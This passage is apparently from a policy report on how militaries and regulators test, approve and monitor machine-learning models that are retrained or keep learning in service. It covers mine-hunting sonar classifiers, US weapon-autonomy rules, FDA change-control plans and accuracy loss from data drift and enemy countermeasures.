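This saves a lot of labelling. If the two versions disagree on 100 patches out of 30,000, an analyst only has to examine those 100. If they never disagree, testers can be 95% confident that the versions differ on fewer than one patch in 10,000, and that the error rate has risen by no more than that. The comparison only works if the archive matches the conditions of use, and any uncertainty about the old version's error rate remains.

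Testing against the archive is weakest at detecting missed mines. At the earlier rate of 20 mines per 10,000 contacts, the archive holds about 60 mines, and even with perfect agreement on all 60, the new version could still miss an extra 5% of mines. A navy would do better to build an archive with far more mines than it expects to meet and report the result for mines separately.

Bayesian methods can give old trials partial credit. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it after each test result. One technique, the power prior, counts each old trial as a fraction w of a new one. Suppose the model is updated weekly, w is the same for every update, each version gets the same number of fresh trials, and no failures occur. The total credit is then that number multiplied by 1 + w + w² and so on, a sum that approaches 1 ÷ (1 − w).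 In the long run, each version therefore needs 2,995 × (1 − w) fresh trials.

| Credit for old trials (w) | Fresh trials per weekly update | Fresh trials per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 155,740 |
| 0.5 | 1,498 | 77,896 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 15,600 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 1,560 |

The amount of testing depends almost entirely on w, and tests of the old version can't show what w should be. Someone has to judge, from what they know about the update, how much of the old behaviour has survived. Researchers working for the Pentagon's operational test office face a similar judgement. Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, report Bayesian approaches that combine results from contractors' tests, developmental tests, live-fire tests, simulations and operational tests. A contractor's trial in a water tank should presumably count for less than a trial at sea, but it's hard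 to say how much less.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer such judgements. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, and the calculation uses the prior consistent with them that gives the most pessimistic result. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a conservative Bayesian approach to new software that people believe is better than the system it replaces. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the old system's record can support a claim about the new system when evidence suggests that the new one is "no worse".

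A weight update doesn't automatically come with such evidence. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on large programs in which the next fix eventually became as likely to do harm as good, and learned models can also suffer catastrophic forgetting. Even when the evidence for each update is strong, the risk adds up over many updates. If assessors are 99% sure that each update is harmless, and the updates are independent, the probability that all 52 in a year are harmless is only 59%. With four updates a year it is 96%. This difference is a good reason to retrain less often and compare versions more carefully.

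### A billion flights and 275 million miles

It may be feasible to run a few thousand trials of a mine detector. Testing alone becomes impractical for much rarer failures, even if the system never changes. The Patriot batteries of 2003 had millions of chances to misidentify friendly aircraft, and testers would need about three million failure-free trials to show an error rate below one in a million.

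Butler and Finelli considered systems that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, roughly the standard for flight controls. A tester running one copy of such a system would expect to wait over a million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also looked at testing faster than real time, which helps with systems that receive few inputs. If a system gets one input a day and can process it in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.32 years. A mine classifier working through stored patches has a similar advantage. However, they pointed out that testers also have to determine whether each answer was correct, and for a real sonar contact that may require a diver.

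Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the updated estimate. The software had improved, but each further improvement took proportionally more testing because most of the faults that appeared often were gone. They also calculated that an observer with no prior beliefs about a program who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

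Driverless cars have since provided a practical example. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A few million miles would be enough for claims about injuries and crashes, which are much more common.

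In September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo reported over 270 million miles without a human driver, close to the figure RAND had given a decade earlier. It also reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. But it doesn't publish a separate result for fatal crashes. When it had 220 million miles of data, Waymo explained that this was too few for a statistically significant result.

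Those miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would leave too little for each version, and it relies on a separate safety process to approve new releases. The pooled figures are good evidence that the service as a whole has been safer than human drivers, but weaker evidence about the newest version. Few naval systems will ever have a comparable record, so their testers will have even less data to split between versions.

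Littlewood and Strigini saw one practical way around the limit, designing the wider system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. They noted that British nuclear guidelines never let designers assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers add separate safety mechanisms. A navy could likewise search a channel twice, with different sensors and models each time.

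If two models each missed one mine in 100, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same mine only once in 10,000. Testers could support the one-in-100 rate for each model with 299 failure-free trials. Real gains are smaller, since separately written programs often failed on the same difficult inputs in experiments. A half-buried mine is hard for almost any model to detect, so testers should try the pair together on hard cases before multiplying their miss rates.

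Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. The arithmetic supports this view, since ordinary testing can establish a failure rate of one in 1,000 for many models but not one in a billion.

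### Simulation, hard cases and proofs

Military testers often have little real data early in a programme, so simulators are attractive because they can supply millions of trials without a ship or a diver. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) adds that companies may keep their training data from the government, which may be unable to share secret data with them. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers also work in different organisations and test with different degrees of realism, which makes their results hard to combine. The paper proposes combining evidence from crude simulations, detailed simulations and live trials, and uses the detection of enemy targets as its example.

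More simulated trials reduce only the statistical uncertainty. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 simulated trials, but one real encounter in 200 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as an unusual layer of mud. If the model fails in half of those encounters, its real failure rate is about 0.0026, which is 26 times the simulated rate. Even a billion more simulated trials would not reveal this, so engineers have to compare the simulator with physical measurements. Freeman and Kerr's work on checking simulations includes a sonar image of an aluminium cylinder buried three centimetres deep in sediment. Measurements like that can show whether a simulator represents buried objects accurately, at least for cylinders in that kind of sediment.

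Rare-event testing concentrates trials in the conditions where failures are likely, then weights the results by how often those conditions occur in use. For example, nearly all of a model's misses might involve mines among boulders, which account for 1% of encounters. To keep these misses' contribution to the overall failure rate below 0.001, the model must miss fewer than 10% of those mines, which testers can show with 29 failure-free trials instead of 2,995. They still need separate evidence that failures elsewhere are negligible. They also need an accurate figure for how often the condition occurs, because if an enemy lays a fifth of the mines among boulders instead of 1%, the true contribution is up to 20 times larger.

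Other tools search for failures without estimating how often they occur. DeepTest, which Seif and colleagues describe, alters the brightness, contrast, scale or rotation of images and looks for combinations that cause errors. This is better suited than random sampling to testing against an intelligent enemy. But a search that finds no errors provides little information about the failure rate, because it doesn't sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur at sea.

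Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a model's behavior on every input in a defined set. For a sonar patch that shows a mine, engineers might try to prove that no change of up to 1% in the brightness of each pixel can change the model's answer to "not a mine". No finite number of trials could check all those changes.

The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. A neuron is a small unit that combines several weighted inputs, and in a common design each one is either on or off. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. Verification software avoids checking most of them by ruling out whole groups. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of this size. Later tools have handled some image networks with millions of weights, mostly for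 narrow properties like the one about brightness.

For larger claims, engineers usually return to statistics. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, studied a network that helps an uncrewed aircraft to taxi by estimating, from a camera image, how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. The network has about 100 layers and over two million adjustable parameters. They used a Bayesian method to estimate the size of the network's errors and the uncertainty in that estimate, and they identified unfamiliar data as a threat to such components.

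Even a perfect proof covers only what engineers can define mathematically. They can specify a 1% change in brightness, but nobody has a mathematical definition of everything that looks like a mine. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software in 1993, arguing that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. A proof about a network also depends on its exact weights, so engineers must repeat the verification after every update.

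*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends proving properties of smaller components and of the connections between them, because direct proofs about very large models are very difficult. On an underwater vehicle, a small conventional program might reject any command that would take the vehicle within two metres of the seabed. If engineers prove that this program works for every possible command, and the model cannot bypass it, the proof remains valid after the model's weights change. The program keeps the vehicle from hitting the bottom, but the navy still has to test whether the model can find mines with its new weights.

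## What do the rules require when a model changes?

A retrained model is a different program from the one that passed its tests, but an organisation that repeated its whole approval process after every small change would release very few updates. The rules therefore distinguish changes that need a new approval from changes that engineers can test and release themselves. The US military defines this distinction with words such as "substantially", which leave a lot to judgement. American medical-device law lets a manufacturer name the changes it expects to make and agree with the regulator in advance which ones will need a new approval.

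### Weapons that select targets

The strictest US military rules on autonomy apply only to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select their own targets and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has chosen. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so the Navy could retrain the model on an unarmed mine-hunting vehicle every week without the directive applying.

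For weapons, testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the system will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside coding errors, so a programme office can't discount failures caused by enemy action. The directive sets no required failure rate or minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing such thresholds. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while carrying out the mission.

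An adaptive adversary can make test results outdated, so the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing, even if the model is fixed.

The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "reliable", requires an AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and requires people to test and assure it within those uses for as long as it exists. This describes a procedure more than a level of performance. A model that misses a tenth of its targets could meet the definition if the department has defined its use and keeps testing it, and a far more accurate model could fail it if a crew takes it into waters that nobody planned for. The definition does not require the weights to stay the same, provided that somebody can test the model often enough.

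### New approval for a changed weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, but the third official changes. A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval because its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, though the directive doesn't define "substantially".

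It also doesn't define "algorithm", so it's unclear whether new weights count as a new algorithm. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that "creates a machine learning or AI model" when run on data. By that definition, the algorithm is the training method, so retraining a model by the same method changes its weights but not its algorithm. The manual's glossary doesn't bind the senior reviewers, who would probably care more about what the weapon fires at after retraining.

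The rule gives programme offices an incentive not to retrain a model, even when it needs retraining. Suppose an enemy adopts a disguise that fools a fixed model. If the programme office leaves the model alone, nobody has modified the weapon, so it needs no new senior review. If engineers retrain the model to recognise the disguise, they have modified a weapon whose expected countermeasures differ from those in the approval, and it may need two senior reviews. The duty to watch for changed conditions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it leads to more tests and not to a new review.

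Several kinds of weapon need no senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select only materiel as targets, not people. The exemption reflects how little time a crew has to respond to incoming missiles. Aegis and Patriot appear to qualify in their automatic modes, though the shootdowns of 2003 show that such weapons can be dangerous. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in urgent cases. Weapons covered by this exemption or a waiver must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

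Those requirements continue after a weapon's first operational test. The Department of Defense requires suitable testing of "any further changes" to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features. This testing must use automated tools, such as simulation, wherever feasible. The head of operational testing can order additional tests for each new or revised "operating state", and a change in how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole weapon.

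This vocabulary suits hand-written software better than learned models. A conventional weapon might have states called searching, tracking and engaging, with fixed rules for moving between them. Retraining usually leaves those states and rules alone but changes which images move the weapon from tracking to engaging. On a narrow reading, a retrained weapon has the same states and needs only a check of its safety features, even if it would now engage a fishing boat that it used to ignore. On a broad reading, the weights are part of the system's state, because the directive defines a state as any "variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", so every update would create a new state. The head of operational testing has to choose between these readings, and the choice could determine whether the weapon goes through an afternoon of automated tests or several months of testing at sea.

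Under the directive, testers have to confirm that people can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. Before fielding, the programme must also show that it can correct unintended behaviour in good time. A fixed model that took two years to replace would do badly against these requirements. They favour fast retraining by people over learning on board, because they are meant to let someone correct the weapon after it has done something wrong.

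According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The department's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the 2023 version in mid-August. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so programme offices presumably still work from the 2023 text.

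### Stating when a model learns

Manual 5000.101 covers much more than the directive because it also applies to AI in unarmed systems, including mine-hunting vehicles. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) and "other advanced types". The manual therefore covers a sonar classifier that keeps learning from operators' labels. It is less clear whether it covers a vehicle that sorts unlabelled contacts into groups and trains itself on the result. Exclusion from the manual doesn't exempt a programme from operational testing in general.

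The manual's four data sets, for training, validation, shared testing and independent testing, are hard to apply to a model that never stops learning. Testers are supposed to use the shared test set when "intended learning is complete". Each version of a periodically retrained model reaches that point, but a continually learning model never does. The independent set must also share no examples with the other sets. If a learning vehicle surveys the range where testers keep their dummy mines, it will have trained on the objects they were saving for the test. The independent set is supposed to grow over time, so testers would have to keep the vehicle away from each new range as well.

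The most useful requirement for a changing model is probably that test plans must state when, how and how often developers train it, and whether training continues during test events. Plans must also name the regression tests and other checks that follow training, and keep track of versions of both the data and the model. Suppose a sonar model learns throughout a five-day trial and detects 85% of dummy mines on Monday and 95% on Friday. The average of 90% is not the detection rate of any single version the navy could field. If the plan had stated that the model would be learning, the testers could have saved its weights each evening and tested Friday's version separately.

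A small change in the training data can cause a large change in the model. The Department of Defense tells testers to account for the fact that training on the same data can produce different models on different runs. Training typically starts from random weights and presents examples in a random order, so two runs can have the same overall accuracy but miss different mines. Each retrained version therefore needs its own check, even if the data is identical.

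The programme manager has to write down the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. The manual sets no standard criteria, so one manager might order a new test whenever recall falls by two percentage points or the vehicle gets a new sonar, while another might wait for an accident. The Pentagon's operational test office reviews the test documents of the programmes it oversees and can object to weak criteria. Smaller programmes get less of this scrutiny.

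Test organisations also have to enable "timely detection of data drift" and support arrangements for alerts, automatic disengagement and a return to earlier versions or safer modes. Returning to an earlier version is straightforward when every version has a number and a test report, but a model that learns on board may have hundreds of earlier versions, and a recent one may have no test evidence of its own. If a bad example has entered the data, going back to a version saved after that point would not fix the problem. The crew would need a saved copy of the last version that testers had approved, and going back to it would discard everything the model had learned since.

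The manual provides for systems that learn in service. Testers must study unexpected behaviour as a system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to its inputs. They must also include data poisoning in live-fire tests, which measure how well a system survives attack, and consider how the learning components give an enemy more ways to attack. Testers have more attacks to try on a model that learns at sea, because it can take in poisoned data on any mission, while a fixed model can be poisoned only through its training data ashore.

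The manual is probably still in force. The department's newest software rule, which took effect in September 2026, relies on the manual's parent instruction for operational testing, although that passage cites two companion manuals and not this one.

### Advice to programme offices and the 2026 software rule

Programme offices must follow directives, instructions and manuals, while guidebooks are only advisory. A manager can therefore disregard the warnings about changing models in the Department of Defense's two 2025 guidebooks without breaking a rule, but leaving the training schedule out of an operational test plan would break one.

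The Department of War's new software rule, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), applies to nearly all of the department's software outside research and prototyping, and it assumes frequent updates. Programme offices are to treat software as "never done" and testing as continuous. Operational testers are to accept results from validated automated tests as evidence if the tests are realistic enough. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, focused on the requirements for developers who use AI to write code, which take up most of the instruction's AI section.

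But a few of its requirements apply to every "AI-enabled capability". The organisation responsible has to work out the risks, define measurable benchmarks, verify satisfactory results before deployment and keep monitoring those benchmarks in operation. This most naturally means that a retrained version counts as a new deployment, so someone must check it first. A model that changes its weights aboard a vehicle does so without a new deployment. Its owners could monitor it, but they would have to argue that the check before the vehicle left port covered every later set of weights.

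The instruction contains no procedure written for retrained models, though it does require recovery and rollback mechanisms in software generally. Programmes must keep a record of models, versions and important data sets, but only for AI that generates or tests software, which would not include a mine classifier. People must also approve "AI-generated changes" to safety-critical functions. If a weight update counted as such a change, this rule would in effect ban learning without human approval in any safety-critical system. The department probably didn't intend that, because the surrounding text is about code.

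It also makes the software acquisition pathway, a route designed for quick, repeated releases, the preferred way to buy software. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether that pathway is enough for AI systems, which also depend on "dynamic data" and "evolving models". The concern is reasonable, because a team can release the same code twice and get different behaviour if the training data changed in between.

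### Britain and NATO

British policy relies more on making named people responsible. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), requires defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers and to get higher-level approval for projects with greater ethical risks. The requirements apply throughout a system's life, so someone remains responsible for a model after it enters service.

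British defence engineers also maintain a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a mine-hunting vehicle, one branch of the argument might be that the vehicle won't hit a diver, with evidence from tests of its collision sensors. Another might be that it finds enough mines, with evidence from sonar trials. Retraining the sonar model invalidates some of the second branch and, if the two systems are separate, none of the first. Engineers can use this method to work out which tests to repeat after any kind of change, but only if they correctly identify what the change might affect, which is hard with learned models.

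Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states, including the UK, to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In 2006, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to also review weapons they had modified since an earlier review. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers can review a retrained model by looking at its new error rates. If a weapon keeps learning after the review, its future weights don't exist yet, so lawyers would have to assess the limits on what it can learn.

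NATO doesn't certify its members' weapons, so its policy is general. Like the American principle, the reliability principle in its 2021 AI strategy calls for well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. It also refers to NATO and national certification procedures. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO called for a shared network of testing facilities across the alliance. In a joint mine hunt, one navy might therefore send its retrained model to another navy's test centre, but it would still decide for itself whether to use the model.

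### Airliners and medical devices

Civil aviation regulators treat models that learn in flight separately from those that don't. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls for different kinds of assurance for "learned" and "learning" systems. Engineers can examine a learned system before approval, but the safety of a learning system has to be shown repeatedly during operation. The agency plans to move step by step and to demand more evidence where a failure would do more harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning draws a sharper distinction, covering models "frozen" at the time of approval and excluding those that learn in operation. The exclusion doesn't ban learning autopilots, but it leaves manufacturers without an accepted method for showing that one is safe.

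Aviation also has a long-standing rule for changes to an approved design. In the United States, a change is "minor" if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are "major" and need fuller approval. Retraining a model that gives pilots advice they can ignore might well be a minor change, but if the model helps to land the aircraft, the manufacturer would struggle to show that retraining had no appreciable effect on reliability.

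The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Many medical devices of moderate risk reach the market after the manufacturer shows the FDA that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. The FDA aims to decide on these submissions within 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. If each review took 90 days, a manufacturer that made four such changes a year, one after another, would have a submission under review for about 360 days of the year.

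In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The agency's 2024 guidance on AI devices divides the plan into a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, judge its performance and deliver the update. If a change follows the plan and meets its criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The device must keep its intended use, and the changes must be specific enough to test. A plan to retrain the model on images from two more types of scanner might qualify, but a statement that the model will improve with experience would not.

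The guidance even allows for changes that software makes automatically and for changes that differ between sites. In principle, a hospital's scanner could keep learning from that hospital's patients. The manufacturer would first have to persuade the FDA that the protocol would catch a harmful update without anyone monitoring it, which is a high standard. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had cleared so far typically had "locked" algorithms, its name for fixed models. Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound pictures of the heart, was an early device with a plan for future changes. The FDA authorised it in 2020, before the law changed.

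Congress also set a rule for companies that want to show that their device is equivalent to a competitor's. They must compare it with the version that the FDA originally cleared, not one later changed under a plan. Without this rule, companies could use each other's updated models as the standard for the next device, and after several rounds nobody would have compared the latest one with anything a regulator had examined directly. A navy runs the same risk if it approves each retrained model by comparing it only with the previous version.

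The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems, has a similar rule for high-risk AI that continues to learn. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification. In both places, the law lets a product change after approval if someone has examined the limits of that change beforehand.

### One retrained model under both sets of rules

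Imagine an uncrewed US Navy boat that can find and fire on enemy fast attack boats without an operator choosing each one. It isn't defending anybody, so it falls outside the exemptions. After six months of fighting, the enemy puts canvas canopies on its boats so that they look like local fishing vessels, and the model's recall drops from 95% to 70%. Engineers add 4,000 labelled pictures of boats with canopies, retrain the model ashore and get recall back up to 93%. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

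The programme's monitoring should detect the fall in recall, and its written criteria should trigger new tests. Testers then run the regression tests in the plan. They also need to add new pictures to the independent test set, especially of fishing boats with canopies, because the most likely dangerous result of this retraining is a model that treats canopies as a sign of a target. A test set from before the enemy changed tactics might contain hardly any pictures of such boats. If the retrained model passes every old test but fires on one canopied fishing boat in 50, only the new pictures will reveal the problem. The programme also has to check that the update hasn't weakened the weapon's critical safety features, and military lawyers review the modification.

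Then someone has to decide whether the weapon's senior approval still covers it after the update. The targets and waters are the same, but the countermeasure is new. If the original reviewers considered disguised boats, the approval probably still applies. If they didn't, the update may need two new reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. That sequence suits a missile that takes years to design better than a model that engineers can retrain in an afternoon, because they will have finished the new version before the first review. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary could waive both reviews but not the tests.

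Suppose instead that the same model were a medical device with an approved change plan. Before the first sale, the manufacturer would have written that it would retrain the model whenever the known targets changed their appearance. The plan would specify how many new pictures to collect, who would label them, how to deliver the update and what results were good enough, for example recall of at least 90% and no more than one false identification in 1,000 harmless boats. When the canopied boats appeared, the engineers would follow the plan and, if the new version met the limits, release it without seeking approval again. The version that fires on one canopied fishing boat in 50 would fail only if the plan had required enough of those boats in the test.

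| Change to the model | US weapon rules | Medical-device rules, with a plan for retraining on known targets |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the same targets | Regression and safety tests; new senior review unlikely | Release if it meets the plan's limits |
| New enemy disguise | Tests; senior review if outside the earlier approval | Release if the plan covers changed appearance |
| New class of target | Tests; senior review likely | New submission |
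| Learning on board | Depends on what the reviewers originally approved | Only if the plan covers automatic changes |

A plan of this kind is weaker in war because a navy can't know the enemy's next disguise, whereas a scanner manufacturer can find out which new scanners hospitals will buy. But the navy can specify in advance how many new pictures it will need for any disguise, which harmless objects to include, how much worse the model may become on old targets and who signs the release. Those decisions are also easier to get right before a war than during one, when there is pressure to accept whatever version is ready.

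US programme offices could do something similar under existing rules. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon needs no new review if an earlier approval covers it, so senior officials could approve a weapon together with stated limits on retraining. The operational test plan already has to include the training schedule and regression tests, and the sustainment plan has to include the triggers for retraining. The military version would lack an outside regulator like the FDA, because the officials who judge whether a weapon has changed "substantially" work for the department that wants to use it.

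### Does any rule forbid learning in service?

None of these rules bans continual learning. Current European aviation guidance comes closest, because it has no route for approving a model that learns in flight. Manual 5000.101 includes tasks for testers of systems that learn from their inputs, and the FDA's guidance provides for automatic changes. Directive 3000.09 doesn't mention continual learning by name, and its senior reviewers could approve a weapon that learns within limits. They would need evidence about every set of weights those limits allow, including ones that don't exist yet.

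The rules make continual learning burdensome because most of them apply to each version of a model. Somebody must verify benchmarks before a version is deployed, compare it with the previous one, keep its weights in case of rollback and decide whether it differs substantially from what the reviewers approved. When a model changes every hour, a programme has to do all this automatically or show that it doesn't have to. The burden also depends on how the model is used. If analysts check an unarmed survey vehicle's contacts afterwards, the extra work may amount to a longer test plan, better record-keeping and some more security tests. For a weapon that selects its own targets, senior officials would have to approve behaviour that nobody has yet observed, which they have strong reason to refuse.

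A programme office can avoid most of this expense by letting its vehicles collect data at sea, retraining the model ashore and releasing numbered versions. But under the rules, each version brings another round of tests and another dispute over whether the model has changed "substantially", so the office has a reason to release fewer of them. The enemy may well change its tactics more often than the office releases new versions.

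## How does a fixed model lose accuracy, and can retraining between missions restore it?

A fixed model loses accuracy when the sensor data it receives, or the right answers for that data, no longer match its training set. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call a change in the inputs data drift. This happens, for example, when a sonar vehicle moves from a sandy seabed to a rocky one. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and right answers changes. If an enemy starts hiding explosives in ordinary oil drums, the right answer for a picture of a drum changes from "not a mine" to "mine".

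Retraining can often restore the lost accuracy. After concept drift, engineers also have to correct the old labels, or the new version will learn from them that oil drums are harmless. But retraining only works if someone can collect and label examples of the new conditions, and if the sensor still records some difference between mines and other objects.

### Rock, murky water and a higher-flying vehicle

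According to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals from small companies, target recognition gets worse in coastal waters because marine life clutters the images. Developers built the existing tools for uniform seabeds with few animals. Alex Campbell, who led Navy work at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), told Bloomberg in 2024 that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii and AI has to adapt to both.

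*Why Domain Matters* (2026) explains that underwater photographs also vary with season, weather and depth, because these affect light, plankton and the water's murkiness. Sonar doesn't need light, but layers of warm and cold water bend its sound, so the season affects it too. The mines also change, as sediment gradually buries some and weed and barnacles grow on others.

A new sensor can have the same effect, and so can an old sensor in a new position. With side-scan sonar over a flat seabed, the length of an object's acoustic shadow follows from geometry:

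shadow length = object height × sideways distance ÷ (sonar height − object height)

A mine half a metre tall and 30 metres to the side casts a 3.3-metre sonar shadow when the vehicle runs five metres above the seabed. If the crew raises the vehicle to ten metres to clear some rocks, the shadow shrinks to 1.6 metres. The mine, sonar and model haven't changed, but a model that learned from long shadows may now miss the mine. *Why Domain Matters* describes a similar case, in which researchers blamed a sea-urchin detector's poor results at one location on blurred and distant pictures taken by the vehicle used there. This explanation is plausible, but they only looked through the failures by eye and did not measure the effect.

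A landmine detector that does well on familiar scenes may fail with new soil, light or clutter, and few studies have tested for this, according to *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding mines on the ground surface from drones and ground robots. Baur and colleagues tested for it in 2020 with the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that aircraft scatter. Their detector was 99.3% accurate on a test set partly withheld from training, but 71.5% accurate on one completely withheld. The data set was small, so the drop could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere.

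A model can also lose accuracy as time passes. For *WILDS*, a 2021 collection of tests for distribution shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on satellite images from before 2013 to recognise how people use buildings and land. The model was about 60% accurate on other images from those years, 53% on images from 2016 onwards, and about 32% on later images of Africa, the region where it did worst.

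Neither example tracks the accuracy of one military model over its years of service. Armed forces rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can only guess how fast a deployed mine detector becomes less accurate.

### Six weeks in Ukraine

Unlike natural changes, an enemy's changes can be aimed at a model's weaknesses. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress about Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite signals. By his account, 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Patt said a new weapon is most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, later reported that Excalibur's hit rate fell below 10% over months, so the six weeks may be too short.

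Excalibur contains no learned target classifier, as far as public descriptions show. The figures measure how fast an enemy can adapt, but they are weak evidence of how a classifier would fail. Other Russian changes are more relevant to learned models. In spring 2024 Russian crews began driving tanks under large metal sheds to protect them from drones. A model trained on pictures of ordinary tanks might well mistake one of these for a farm building. Retraining should help, since new pictures were soon available and a shed on tracks still looks different from a farm building.

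Retraining can't help with every countermeasure. In 2024, Russian and then Ukrainian units began to control drones through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind the aircraft. Jammers can't break this link, and because the drone and pilot exchange no radio signals, a model that detects drones by those signals has nothing to learn from, however many examples engineers label. The defenders need a camera, a microphone or a radar instead. Before paying for retraining, it is worth checking whether an experienced operator can still find the target in the sensor data.

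### From new data to a new version

Suppose a navy moves its mine-hunting vehicles from a sandy bay to a rocky strait. It lays 60 dummy mines there, searches for them, and finds that the model's recall has fallen from 95% to about 75%.

The vehicles have to bring back pictures of the whole seabed, including places where the model raised no alarm, or the missed mines won't get into the training set. On larger ships, even saving the data can be difficult. Campbell said in *DIU Is Vehicle for Boosting Navy Technology* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) that a destroyer's systems generate terabytes a day and that the Navy had a lot of room to improve how it stores this data and gets it to engineers. In March 2026 the company Applied Intuition delivered a kit called DECK, which continuously collects data aboard ship and prepares it for training, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous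 data pipelines for AI development* (2026).

Then someone has to label the data. For radar, Campbell described a person watching a playback and deciding that one signal is an airliner and another is a seagull. If the survey of the strait produces 10,000 sonar contacts and an analyst spends ten seconds on each, labelling takes about 28 hours. The labels are still only the analyst's judgments of sonar images, and they can be wrong. The crew knows where the dummy mines are, but it can only be sure about any other doubtful contact by sending a diver or a vehicle with a camera.

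Engineers now divide the dummy mines into two groups, for example 40 for training and 20 for testing. All the pictures of one mine must go into the same group, or the test will include mines the model was trained on. They train the new version on a mixture of rocky and sandy pictures so that it doesn't lose accuracy on sand.

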